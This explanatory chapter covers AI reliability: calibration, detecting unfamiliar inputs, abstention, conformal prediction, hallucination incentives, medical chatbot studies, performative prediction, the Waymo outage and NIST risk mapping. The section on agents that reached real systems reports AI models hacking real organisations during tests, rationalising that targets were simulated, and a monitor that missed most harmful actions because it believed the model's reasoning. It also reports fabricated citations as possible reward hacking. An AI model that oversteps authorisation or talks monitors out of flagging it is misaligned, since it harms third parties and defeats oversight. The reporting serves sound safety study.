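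| Confidence bin | Average confidence | Images | Correct | Share correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 100 | 52 | 52% | 3 |
| 60–70% | 65% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 5 |
| 70–80% | 75% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 5 |
| 80–90% | 85% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 10 |
| 90–100% | 95% | 400 | 348 | 87% | 8 |

This model is overconfident in every bin. A radiologist who took the top bin at face value would expect 20 errors in its 400 images and get 52. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the images:

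$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

For this table it comes to 7 percentage points. Developers can often reduce it without retraining the model by displaying 87 percent when the model's output is about 95 percent and adjusting the other bins in the same way.

A tool can be well calibrated without being useful. One that gave every X-ray from primary care a 1.4 percent chance of lung cancer would be perfectly calibrated on average, but it would not help anyone decide which image to read first. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a language model that is always wrong but has a calibration error of zero because it attaches zero confidence to every answer.

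A model's calibration also depends on the population it is used on. For example, the two eye-disease networks were equally well calibrated on four familiar cameras but differed in calibration on a fifth.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also check whether an input resembles its training data before anyone relies on the answer. This check can enforce some of the system's knowledge limits, the conditions outside which nobody should rely on its output. In its framework, NIST asks organisations to document these limits.

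One common detector flags a new image as unfamiliar if it is too far from the training images. The network turns each image into a list of features, and images with similar features lie close together. The detector then measures the distance from the new image to, say, its tenth-nearest training image. To choose the threshold, developers run the same calculation on familiar images held out from training and pick the distance that only 5 percent of them exceed. Other detectors use the model's confidence or an estimate of how probable the image is.

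Suppose 20 of a day's 1,000 X-rays come from a new scanner and the detector catches 80 percent of them. It flags those 16 and 49 of the 980 familiar images, so about three-quarters of its alarms are false. Even a correct alarm shows only that the image is unusual. The model may still read it correctly, and may misread an ordinary-looking image because it relies on a shortcut.

The choice of score matters a great deal. A model can be most confident where its predictions are least reliable. The drug model, for example, predicted entry to the brain most strongly for molecules unlike its training data, even though those molecules seldom got there. Estimates of how probable an input is can also mislead. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and collaborators reported that networks trained to model photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than those photographs.

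Better scores would help, but some limits apply to every detector. Let α be the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags and β the share of unfamiliar ones. Then

$$\beta \leq \alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P_X, Q_X)$$

The last term, the total variation distance, is the largest difference, over all sets of possible inputs, between how often old and new inputs fall in the same set. The inputs a detector flags are one such set, so β cannot exceed α by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.3 and the detector flags 5 percent of familiar images, it can catch at most 35 percent of the new ones. If the hospital decides to count smaller nodules as suspicious, the images stay the same and the distance is zero. The detector then raises no more alarms than before, although some of the model's answers have become wrong.

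A large statistical distance between familiar and new inputs makes detection possible but does not ensure it, because developers have to choose the detector before they see the new inputs. Any detector must accept most familiar inputs without flagging them, and an unfamiliar population could consist entirely of inputs that it accepts. Developers therefore need some idea of which changes are plausible, which in medical imaging has to come from people who know the scanners and the patients.

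### Declining to answer

With a confidence score, a system can abstain whenever the score is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it still answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and the error rate among the answers that remain. The 1,000 X-rays from the calibration example give these figures:

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
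|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 250 | 25.0% |
| 70% | 80% | 162 | 20.3% |
| 80% | 60% | 102 | 17.0% |
| 90% | 40% | 52 | 13.0% |

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *k* points and an abstention earns nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being correct is worth giving if

$$p - k(1 - p) \geq 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p \geq \frac{k}{k + 1}$$

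*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates assistants that answer from a collection of documents. It uses a penalty of 4 points for each wrong answer, so an assistant should answer only when it is at least 80 percent likely to be right. With the same penalty, answering every X-ray in the example scores −250 points, while answering only above a threshold of 80 percent scores 90 and above 90 percent scores 140. The higher threshold scores better because the model is overconfident. Answers it gives with 80–90 percent confidence are right only 75 percent of the time, so each loses a quarter of a point on average.

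Abstention also works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, a higher threshold discards the same share of right and wrong answers. Someone still has to handle the cases the system declines. At the 90 percent threshold, radiologists would get no help with 600 of the 1,000 images, which may be unacceptable in a department that bought the tool because it was short of staff.

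### Conformal prediction

A system can also respond to uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the 1990s, turns the scores of almost any model into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a target of 90 percent, the recipe is:

1. Hold back *n* labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
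2. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score would be at most *q*, which means every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

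Suppose the X-ray model chooses between pneumonia, a tumour and neither, and the hospital has 99 calibration cases. The position is 0.9 × 100, so *q* is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.72, the system outputs every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 28 percent.

| Patient | Pneumonia | Tumour | Neither | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 6% | 3% | Pneumonia |
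| B | 52% | 41% | 7% | Pneumonia or tumour |
| C | 38% | 33% | 29% | Any of the three |

The size of the set shows how uncertain the model is. Radiologists would probably look at patient B's image with a particular question in mind.

The guarantee holds however the model works, even if its probabilities are not calibrated. But the new case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that all 100 cases are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to hold any position among the 100, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. Whenever it is, the output contains the correct answer.

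The guaranteed 90 percent is an average over patients and over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 calibration cases, a hospital's long-run hit rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90 percent. Like an average error rate, the 90 percent average can also hide repeated failures in a small group of patients. Even a poor model can meet the guarantee by giving most patients all three answers.

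Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If a new scanner blurs the images, the correct answer might get a probability of 28 percent or more in only 70 percent of cases. The hit rate would then be 70 percent, while the screen still promised 90. In general, for a target miss rate α,

$$P_Q\left(Y \in C(X)\right) \geq 1 - \alpha - \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

where *C(X)* is the set of answers and the distance now compares images and diagnoses together. A hospital cannot estimate that distance from unlabelled images. It can, however, label 99 cases from the new scanner and repeat the recipe, which restores the guarantee without retraining the model, though probably with larger sets. If only the mix of images has changed, and the hospital can estimate by how much, it can instead give more weight to the old calibration cases that resemble its new patients.

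### Why language models state falsehoods confidently

Chatbots usually answer in fluent sentences with no confidence figure, and a false sentence reads much like a true one. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different, specific and wrong answer. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

One cause arises in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces falsehoods even if the text contains none. Imagine using the model to sort statements into true and false according to how probable it makes them. If it only ever generated true statements, it would be good at this sorting. So if the sorting is hard, generating only true statements must be hard as well. They prove that

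$$\mathrm{err} \geq 2 \times \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of generated statements that are false and err_sort is the error rate when sorting an even mixture of true and false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could make. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so this ratio is small. The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to push towards zero. If sorting goes wrong 10 percent of the time, then, roughly 20 percent or more of the generated statements are false.

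Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of them wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

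Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, and it has reduced hallucination. The second part of the argument, which first appeared in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), is that the problem persists because benchmarks reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than declining to answer. Only one of the ten influential evaluations that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers choose between models partly by these scores, so they tend to choose the ones that guess.

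Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy score, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Similarly, when *AgenticFinBench* (2026) took hallucinated claims into account in scoring AI agents on financial tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from fifth to first.

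Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can decide whether to guess or decline based on the penalty for errors. To test this, they had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this precaution cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 percent. With the rule stated and one point deducted for each error, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The precaution helped all four models at every penalty the researchers tried. Without it, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three points or more, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

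### Are incentives the real cause?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that hallucination comes from the architecture of language models and that no scoring rule can remove it. A language model always produces a next token and cannot check a claim against the world. In their view, it also has no internal representation of what it does and doesn't know, and a refusal is one more learned pattern of words. They report preventing all false answers in their tests with an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks those it cannot confirm.

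That result shows that external checks work where a suitable database exists, but incentives may still matter. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions, so a model can learn to decline to answer. There is also evidence that models contain usable signs of their own errors. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 small open models lists of paired words and asked which word went with which. When a model answered wrongly, a simple classifier reading its internal activity found the right answer about 20 percentage points more often than a random choice from the list would. Disagreement between the classifier and the model's answer detected errors better than the model's confidence did, but not clearly better than a standard measure of how spread out the model's probabilities were. The task was artificial, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

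*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger, mathematical version of the structural argument, a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both can be right, since a model that declines a question doesn't give the true answer but doesn't state a false one either.

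Other critics accept that incentives matter but doubt that benchmarks are the main ones. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that users would abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30 percent of their questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people whose ratings guide later training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If these critics are right, better benchmarks would remove only one of the rewards for guessing.

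The most direct test so far is inconclusive. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models from different stages of training. Training after pretraining raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8 to 56.7 percent. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the fully trained versions but not in the original pretrained ones. This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they did not have. An experiment that changed the reward during training could distinguish between the two explanations.

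### How often leading models guess wrongly in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Its hallucination rate considers only the questions a model did not get right, and is the share of those to which the model gave a wrong answer.

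$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed the lowest rate in December 2026 as 4 percent, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. In April the lowest had been 17 percent, on an older set of questions. A low rate does not show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score zero. The next lowest rate in December was 8 percent, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

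The most knowledgeable models guess much more. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model gave wrong answers to about 12 percent of the questions, more than half of the 21 percent it did not get right.

Newer versions of a model sometimes guess more than older ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was 72.6 percent, up from 63.6 percent for Fable 5, although Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate. Claude Opus 5's rate was 50 percent, 14 points above its predecessor's, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

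Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable, and even a single developer's figure can change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 percent on another measure, then 2 percent later the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance.

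Whether Fable 5.2 guesses too much depends on how serious an error would be for the user. If one point is deducted for each error, its answers to 100 of these questions score 67 points. If four points are deducted, they score about 31. If nine are deducted, as might be appropriate for questions about a dose or a legal deadline, they score about −29, and a user who cannot check the answers would be better off without any of them.

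## How do users and surroundings produce unexpected impacts?

The effect of a model's answer depends on whether the user notices a mistake or ignores a correct answer, so a model can do well in tests and still have bad effects once people rely on it. The same can happen when its predictions change the outcomes they predict, when many copies need help at once, or when it can act on real systems.

### Trusting too much or too little

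Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the X-ray tool reads 90 of 100 images correctly. A radiologist who always agrees with it makes 10 mistakes. A more sceptical colleague corrects 5 of the tool's 10 errors but also overrules 18 of its 90 correct readings, and so makes 23 mistakes. If the tool is right with probability *a*, and the user keeps a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, then

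$$\text{accuracy of user and tool together} = ak + (1 - a)c$$

For the sceptical radiologist, *k* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, which gives 77 percent. A general warning that the tool makes mistakes would probably raise *c* and lower *k*. With a tool this accurate, a change in *k* affects the result nine times as much as an equal change in *c*, so the warning could easily make the results worse.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. The AI alone outperformed them in both cases. The paper's own randomised study tested whether chatbots help people without medical training.

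### Medical advice from chatbots

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. In 2024, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three chatbots or to join a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used an internet search or their own knowledge.

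The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how the models did alone and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant.

| Model | Alone: right course of action | Alone: relevant condition | With a participant: relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

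The participants' own final answers were much worse. Whichever chatbot they used, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Part of the problem was that users gave the chatbots incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of these, the user mentioned further symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

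Participants also made poor use of the chatbots' replies. When a relevant condition came up in the conversation, they left it out of their final answer about half the time or more. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. Because they both rejected correct suggestions and accepted incorrect ones, urging them to trust the chatbot more, or less, would not have solved both problems.

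The models' brittleness made the choice harder. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A chatbot correctly told one of them to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The usual tests did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on a topic where fewer than 20 percent of the people using it answered correctly. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did. Their success on a scenario showed no relationship to real people's success in naming conditions, and only a weak relationship to real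 people's success in choosing what to do.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. Bean and colleagues expect later models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. The participants were also acting out common illnesses, so the study cannot show how well people describe symptoms when they are frightened or in pain.

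### Predictions that change what they predict

Some predictions affect the outcomes they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift in response to a model's deployment. Sepsis alerts would be an example if they lead doctors to order more tests and therefore record more sepsis.

Suppose a clinic predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and gives the same slot to two people when the risk is high. Double-booking leads to long waits, and 30 percent of the double-booked patients stay away, but only 10 percent would if they had their own slots. A model that predicts 30 percent for these patients is perfectly calibrated because the clinic double-books them in response, and a model that predicts 10 percent is also perfectly calibrated because they keep their own slots. If the clinic used the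 first model, it could not tell by comparing predictions with outcomes that the model was causing two-thirds of these patients' missed appointments.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that developers can always efficiently find predictions that influence outcomes and remain calibrated, but that such predictions are not always desirable.

The relevant error is the one that occurs after people start to act on the model's output. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this the performative risk. If $P_f$ is the population of cases that arises once model *f* is in use, it is

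$$\mathrm{PR}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim P_f}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

A held-out test cannot measure this, because its cases date from before the model's release.

Some predictions undermine themselves instead. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which lead drivers to avoid roads they expect to be slow. Suppose that when the forecast time to cross a bridge is *p* minutes, the actual time is 60 − *p*/2. A forecast of 50 minutes then produces a crossing time of 35. If the developers retrain on that result and forecast 35, the crossing takes 42.5 minutes, and with further retraining the forecast approaches 40, which is correct. But if drivers react more strongly, so that the actual time is 100 − 1.5*p*, retraining makes the errors grow. A forecast of 40 would still be correct, but starting from 42, successive rounds produce crossing times of 37, 44.5,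 and 33.25 minutes.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that this effect made reliable economic forecasts impossible. Later scholars showed that a self-consistent forecast exists in principle if outcomes respond smoothly to predictions. But ordinary retraining may not find it, as the bridge example shows.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites evidence that price estimates from Zillow, an American property website, directly affect sale prices. If a house would have sold for $400,000, but an estimate of $440,000 leads the buyer and seller to agree on $420,000, the recorded error is $20,000. The estimate was $40,000 too high, but half of that error goes unrecorded because the estimate raised the sale price.

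### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes.

Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. A test of one car at one dark traffic light would probably have gone well too. But in a larger outage one Saturday, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark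 intersections.

The outage was so large that many cars needed an answer at the same time. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

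A simple calculation shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose 800 cars each request help once every two hours of driving, and the remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, about 400 arrive each hour, rarely more than 440, and the staff can easily keep up. Now suppose a power cut doubles the rate to one request per car for every hour of driving. The queue grows until 200 cars, a quarter of the fleet, are stopped and blocking the road. The 600 cars still driving then make about 600 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer, and each stopped car waits about 20 minutes.

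Waymo's real figures may be quite different. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks, so lost connections may have contributed to the delays. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and gives no figures for lost connections.

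Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96 percent of them. The count includes stops for ordinary traffic and other reasons, so it overstates how often dark traffic lights stranded a car. At the hearing, officials said people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

The city's records show the consequences more clearly. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reports involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed firefighters, including those heading to the substation fire that had caused the outage. SFMTA believes the records miss many incidents, because staff put emergencies before paperwork, but it acknowledges that the cars'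 effects are hard to separate from those of the outage.

The backup arrangements became overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. Reports about the cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Cancelling rides does not remove cars from the streets, and many probably still had to pass dark traffic lights to reach a depot.

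Where the cars waited also mattered. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the episode shows why the industry's standard for automated driving needs a stricter definition of the "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it cannot complete its trip. Stopping may reduce one car's risk of a collision, but hundreds of cars stopped in traffic lanes can block ambulances.

Waymo called the combination of circumstances a novel challenge. SFMTA replied that widespread power and communications failures are certain to happen and that companies should plan for them. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response. A large outage and slow replies were both foreseeable, but Waymo had kept a procedure from its early deployment without adjusting it to the size of its fleet.

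Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as being without power, so the cars there ask for confirmation less often. These changes address the cause of this queue, but other conditions can affect many cars at once. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. In November the company paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

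### Agents that reached real systems

Waymo's cars caused trouble by stopping when they were uncertain, but an AI agent, which acts through software tools, can cause harm by carrying on. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. On 9 September, the company disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

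Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to find secret information hidden on another machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this in depth |
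| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Stopped after concluding that the system was real |

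The error in the test environment came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither knew the machines were online. They had not checked every connection beforehand and did not monitor the tests as they ran. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model could attack. To measure the models' full ability, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking that it includes in its products. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

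In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they took their targets to be simulated. It changed its view in September, concluding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it should not have judged what the models believed solely from what they said. It now attributes part of the harm to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

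The evidence for this comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents with altered information. Given stronger hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise them as coming from a real system. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of the repeated runs.

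This kind of behaviour can also occur without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later simulated such an exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent of runs, respectively. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models' actions are also harder to interpret because, when they concluded that the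 test was a simulation, they were right.

Anthropic found no single cause in its training. One possible cause is distribution shift. Many of the training exercises were simulations, so the models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever the evidence is unclear. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on some exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. It released a version trained without those exercises, partly because employees found that version much more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

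These are Anthropic's judgements about its own models, and it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate. Anthropic does not regard the behaviour as a new kind of misalignment, since it had seen milder forms before, but it had not expected the consequences to be so severe.

Adding another AI system as a monitor might not have prevented these incidents. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident to a monitor it uses to review its models' work afterward. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written argument that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about half.

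## How does risk mapping look for limits before deployment?

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines in their hacking tests were online. NIST's *Map*, a guide to risk mapping, recommends documenting an AI system's connections to outside networks, including the internet. Had the two companies done this, someone would at least have been responsible for finding out whether the machines were online. Risk mapping consists largely of asking such questions before deployment, when people can still change the design, restrict the system's use or decide not to deploy it.

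The guide is one chapter of the Playbook, a collection of suggested actions and questions that accompanies NIST's risk management framework. The framework divides the work into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting and its risks, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response. NIST expects most organisations to start with Map once they have policies in place, and to return to it as the system or its setting changes.

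### The five parts of Map

Map contains 18 numbered items in five groups.

| Group | What the organisation documents | For the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1: context | Purpose, users, setting, relevant laws, and how much risk it will accept | The tool reorders a queue, and radiologists still read every image |
| Map 2: categorisation | The task, the system's knowledge limits, and how developers tested it | It classifies images, and its developers tested it on adults |
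| Map 3: capabilities and costs | Expected benefits, the cost of errors, the scope of use, and who will oversee the system | Some patients get faster reports and others get slower ones |
| Map 4: components | Risks from other companies' data, models and software | The hospital cannot inspect the model it is buying |
| Map 5: impacts | How likely and how serious each effect is, and how outsiders can report others | A missed tumour may delay treatment by months |

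Under Map 1, an organisation also considers whether it needs AI at all. In the LungIMPACT trial, the AI flags sped up reports but not diagnoses, because the delays came after the report. A hospital that first timed each step between X-ray and diagnosis might have concluded that extra CT appointments would help its patients more than a reordered queue.

NIST recommends that people from several fields do the mapping together. It warns that teams without complete written requirements may overlook what users need, fall into groupthink and concentrate only on the computing. For the X-ray tool, a radiographer would be useful because they take the images and know which scanners produce the odd ones.

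Map 4 matters to any hospital that buys a model from a supplier. NIST advises treating a supplier's obstruction of risk mapping as a sign of increased risk. If the supplier will not reveal which scanners produced the training images, the hospital cannot tell whether the model was trained on images like its own. The hospital should record the missing information as a finding, because a blank in the file could be mistaken for an absence of problems.

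### Knowledge limits and test data

Map 2.2 covers knowledge limits. The X-ray tool's documentation might say that it is for frontal images of adults from three scanner models, and that nobody should rely on it for children or for portable X-rays taken on the wards. According to NIST, developers should then test these limits to confirm and refine them. The first version is often partly a guess. For example, developers may exclude children because the training data contained few of them, without having measured how badly the model reads their X-rays.

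Documentation helps only if it reaches the person who acts on the output. A radiologist who sees "not suspicious" beside a child's X-ray gains nothing from a warning deep in a manual. NIST therefore recommends testing people and the system together in conditions close to real use, and checking that users understand what they see. In the study by Bean and colleagues, only this kind of test revealed how much worse people using the chatbots did than the chatbots alone.

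Map 2.3 covers test design and data selection. NIST warns that developers may pick a dataset because it is easy to get, even if it doesn't suit the task. It suggests asking when the data was collected, what errors it contains and whether it still represents the place where the system will work.

It also suggests documenting proxies, such as the billing codes that stood in for sepsis in Epic's original model. A hospital that asked how Epic had identified sepsis cases could have learned about the difference in definitions before installing the model. It would still have needed a local test to measure how much the difference mattered.

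### Why a narrow scope is easier to map

Under Map 3.3, organisations should specify how widely they will use a system. NIST observes that a narrow scope makes risks easier to map, measure and manage. For example, suppose the hospital wants a separate error rate for each combination of scanner, referral type and age group, and needs 1,000 labelled images for each. With three scanners, two referral types and two age groups, there are 12 combinations, so it needs 12,000 images. If it expands to six scanners, three referral types and three age groups, there are 54 combinations and it needs 54,000 images.

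No complete list of uses exists for an open-ended chatbot, because users can ask it anything. NIST cites public chatbots as an example of systems whose risks may be difficult to map, and contrasts them with a chatbot that handles one task using template replies and a fixed sequence of steps. Organisations can also narrow a system's scope by limiting the regions where it operates or how long it runs before retraining.

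The narrower system is also less useful, so people may be tempted to use it outside its scope, for example when the ward has a portable X-ray to read and no radiologist on duty. NIST calls this "off-label" use, after the practice of prescribing a drug for an unapproved purpose. It tells organisations to review such use, especially where the risks are high.

### Likelihood, magnitude and the decision to proceed

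In Map 3.2, NIST suggests asking who or what could be harmed, when, and how. Map 5.1 then calls for an estimate of each impact's likelihood and magnitude. The evidence can come from the system's expected use, earlier uses of AI in similar settings, public reports of incidents, and people outside the project. An organisation may rate each impact red, amber or green, or run a simulation.

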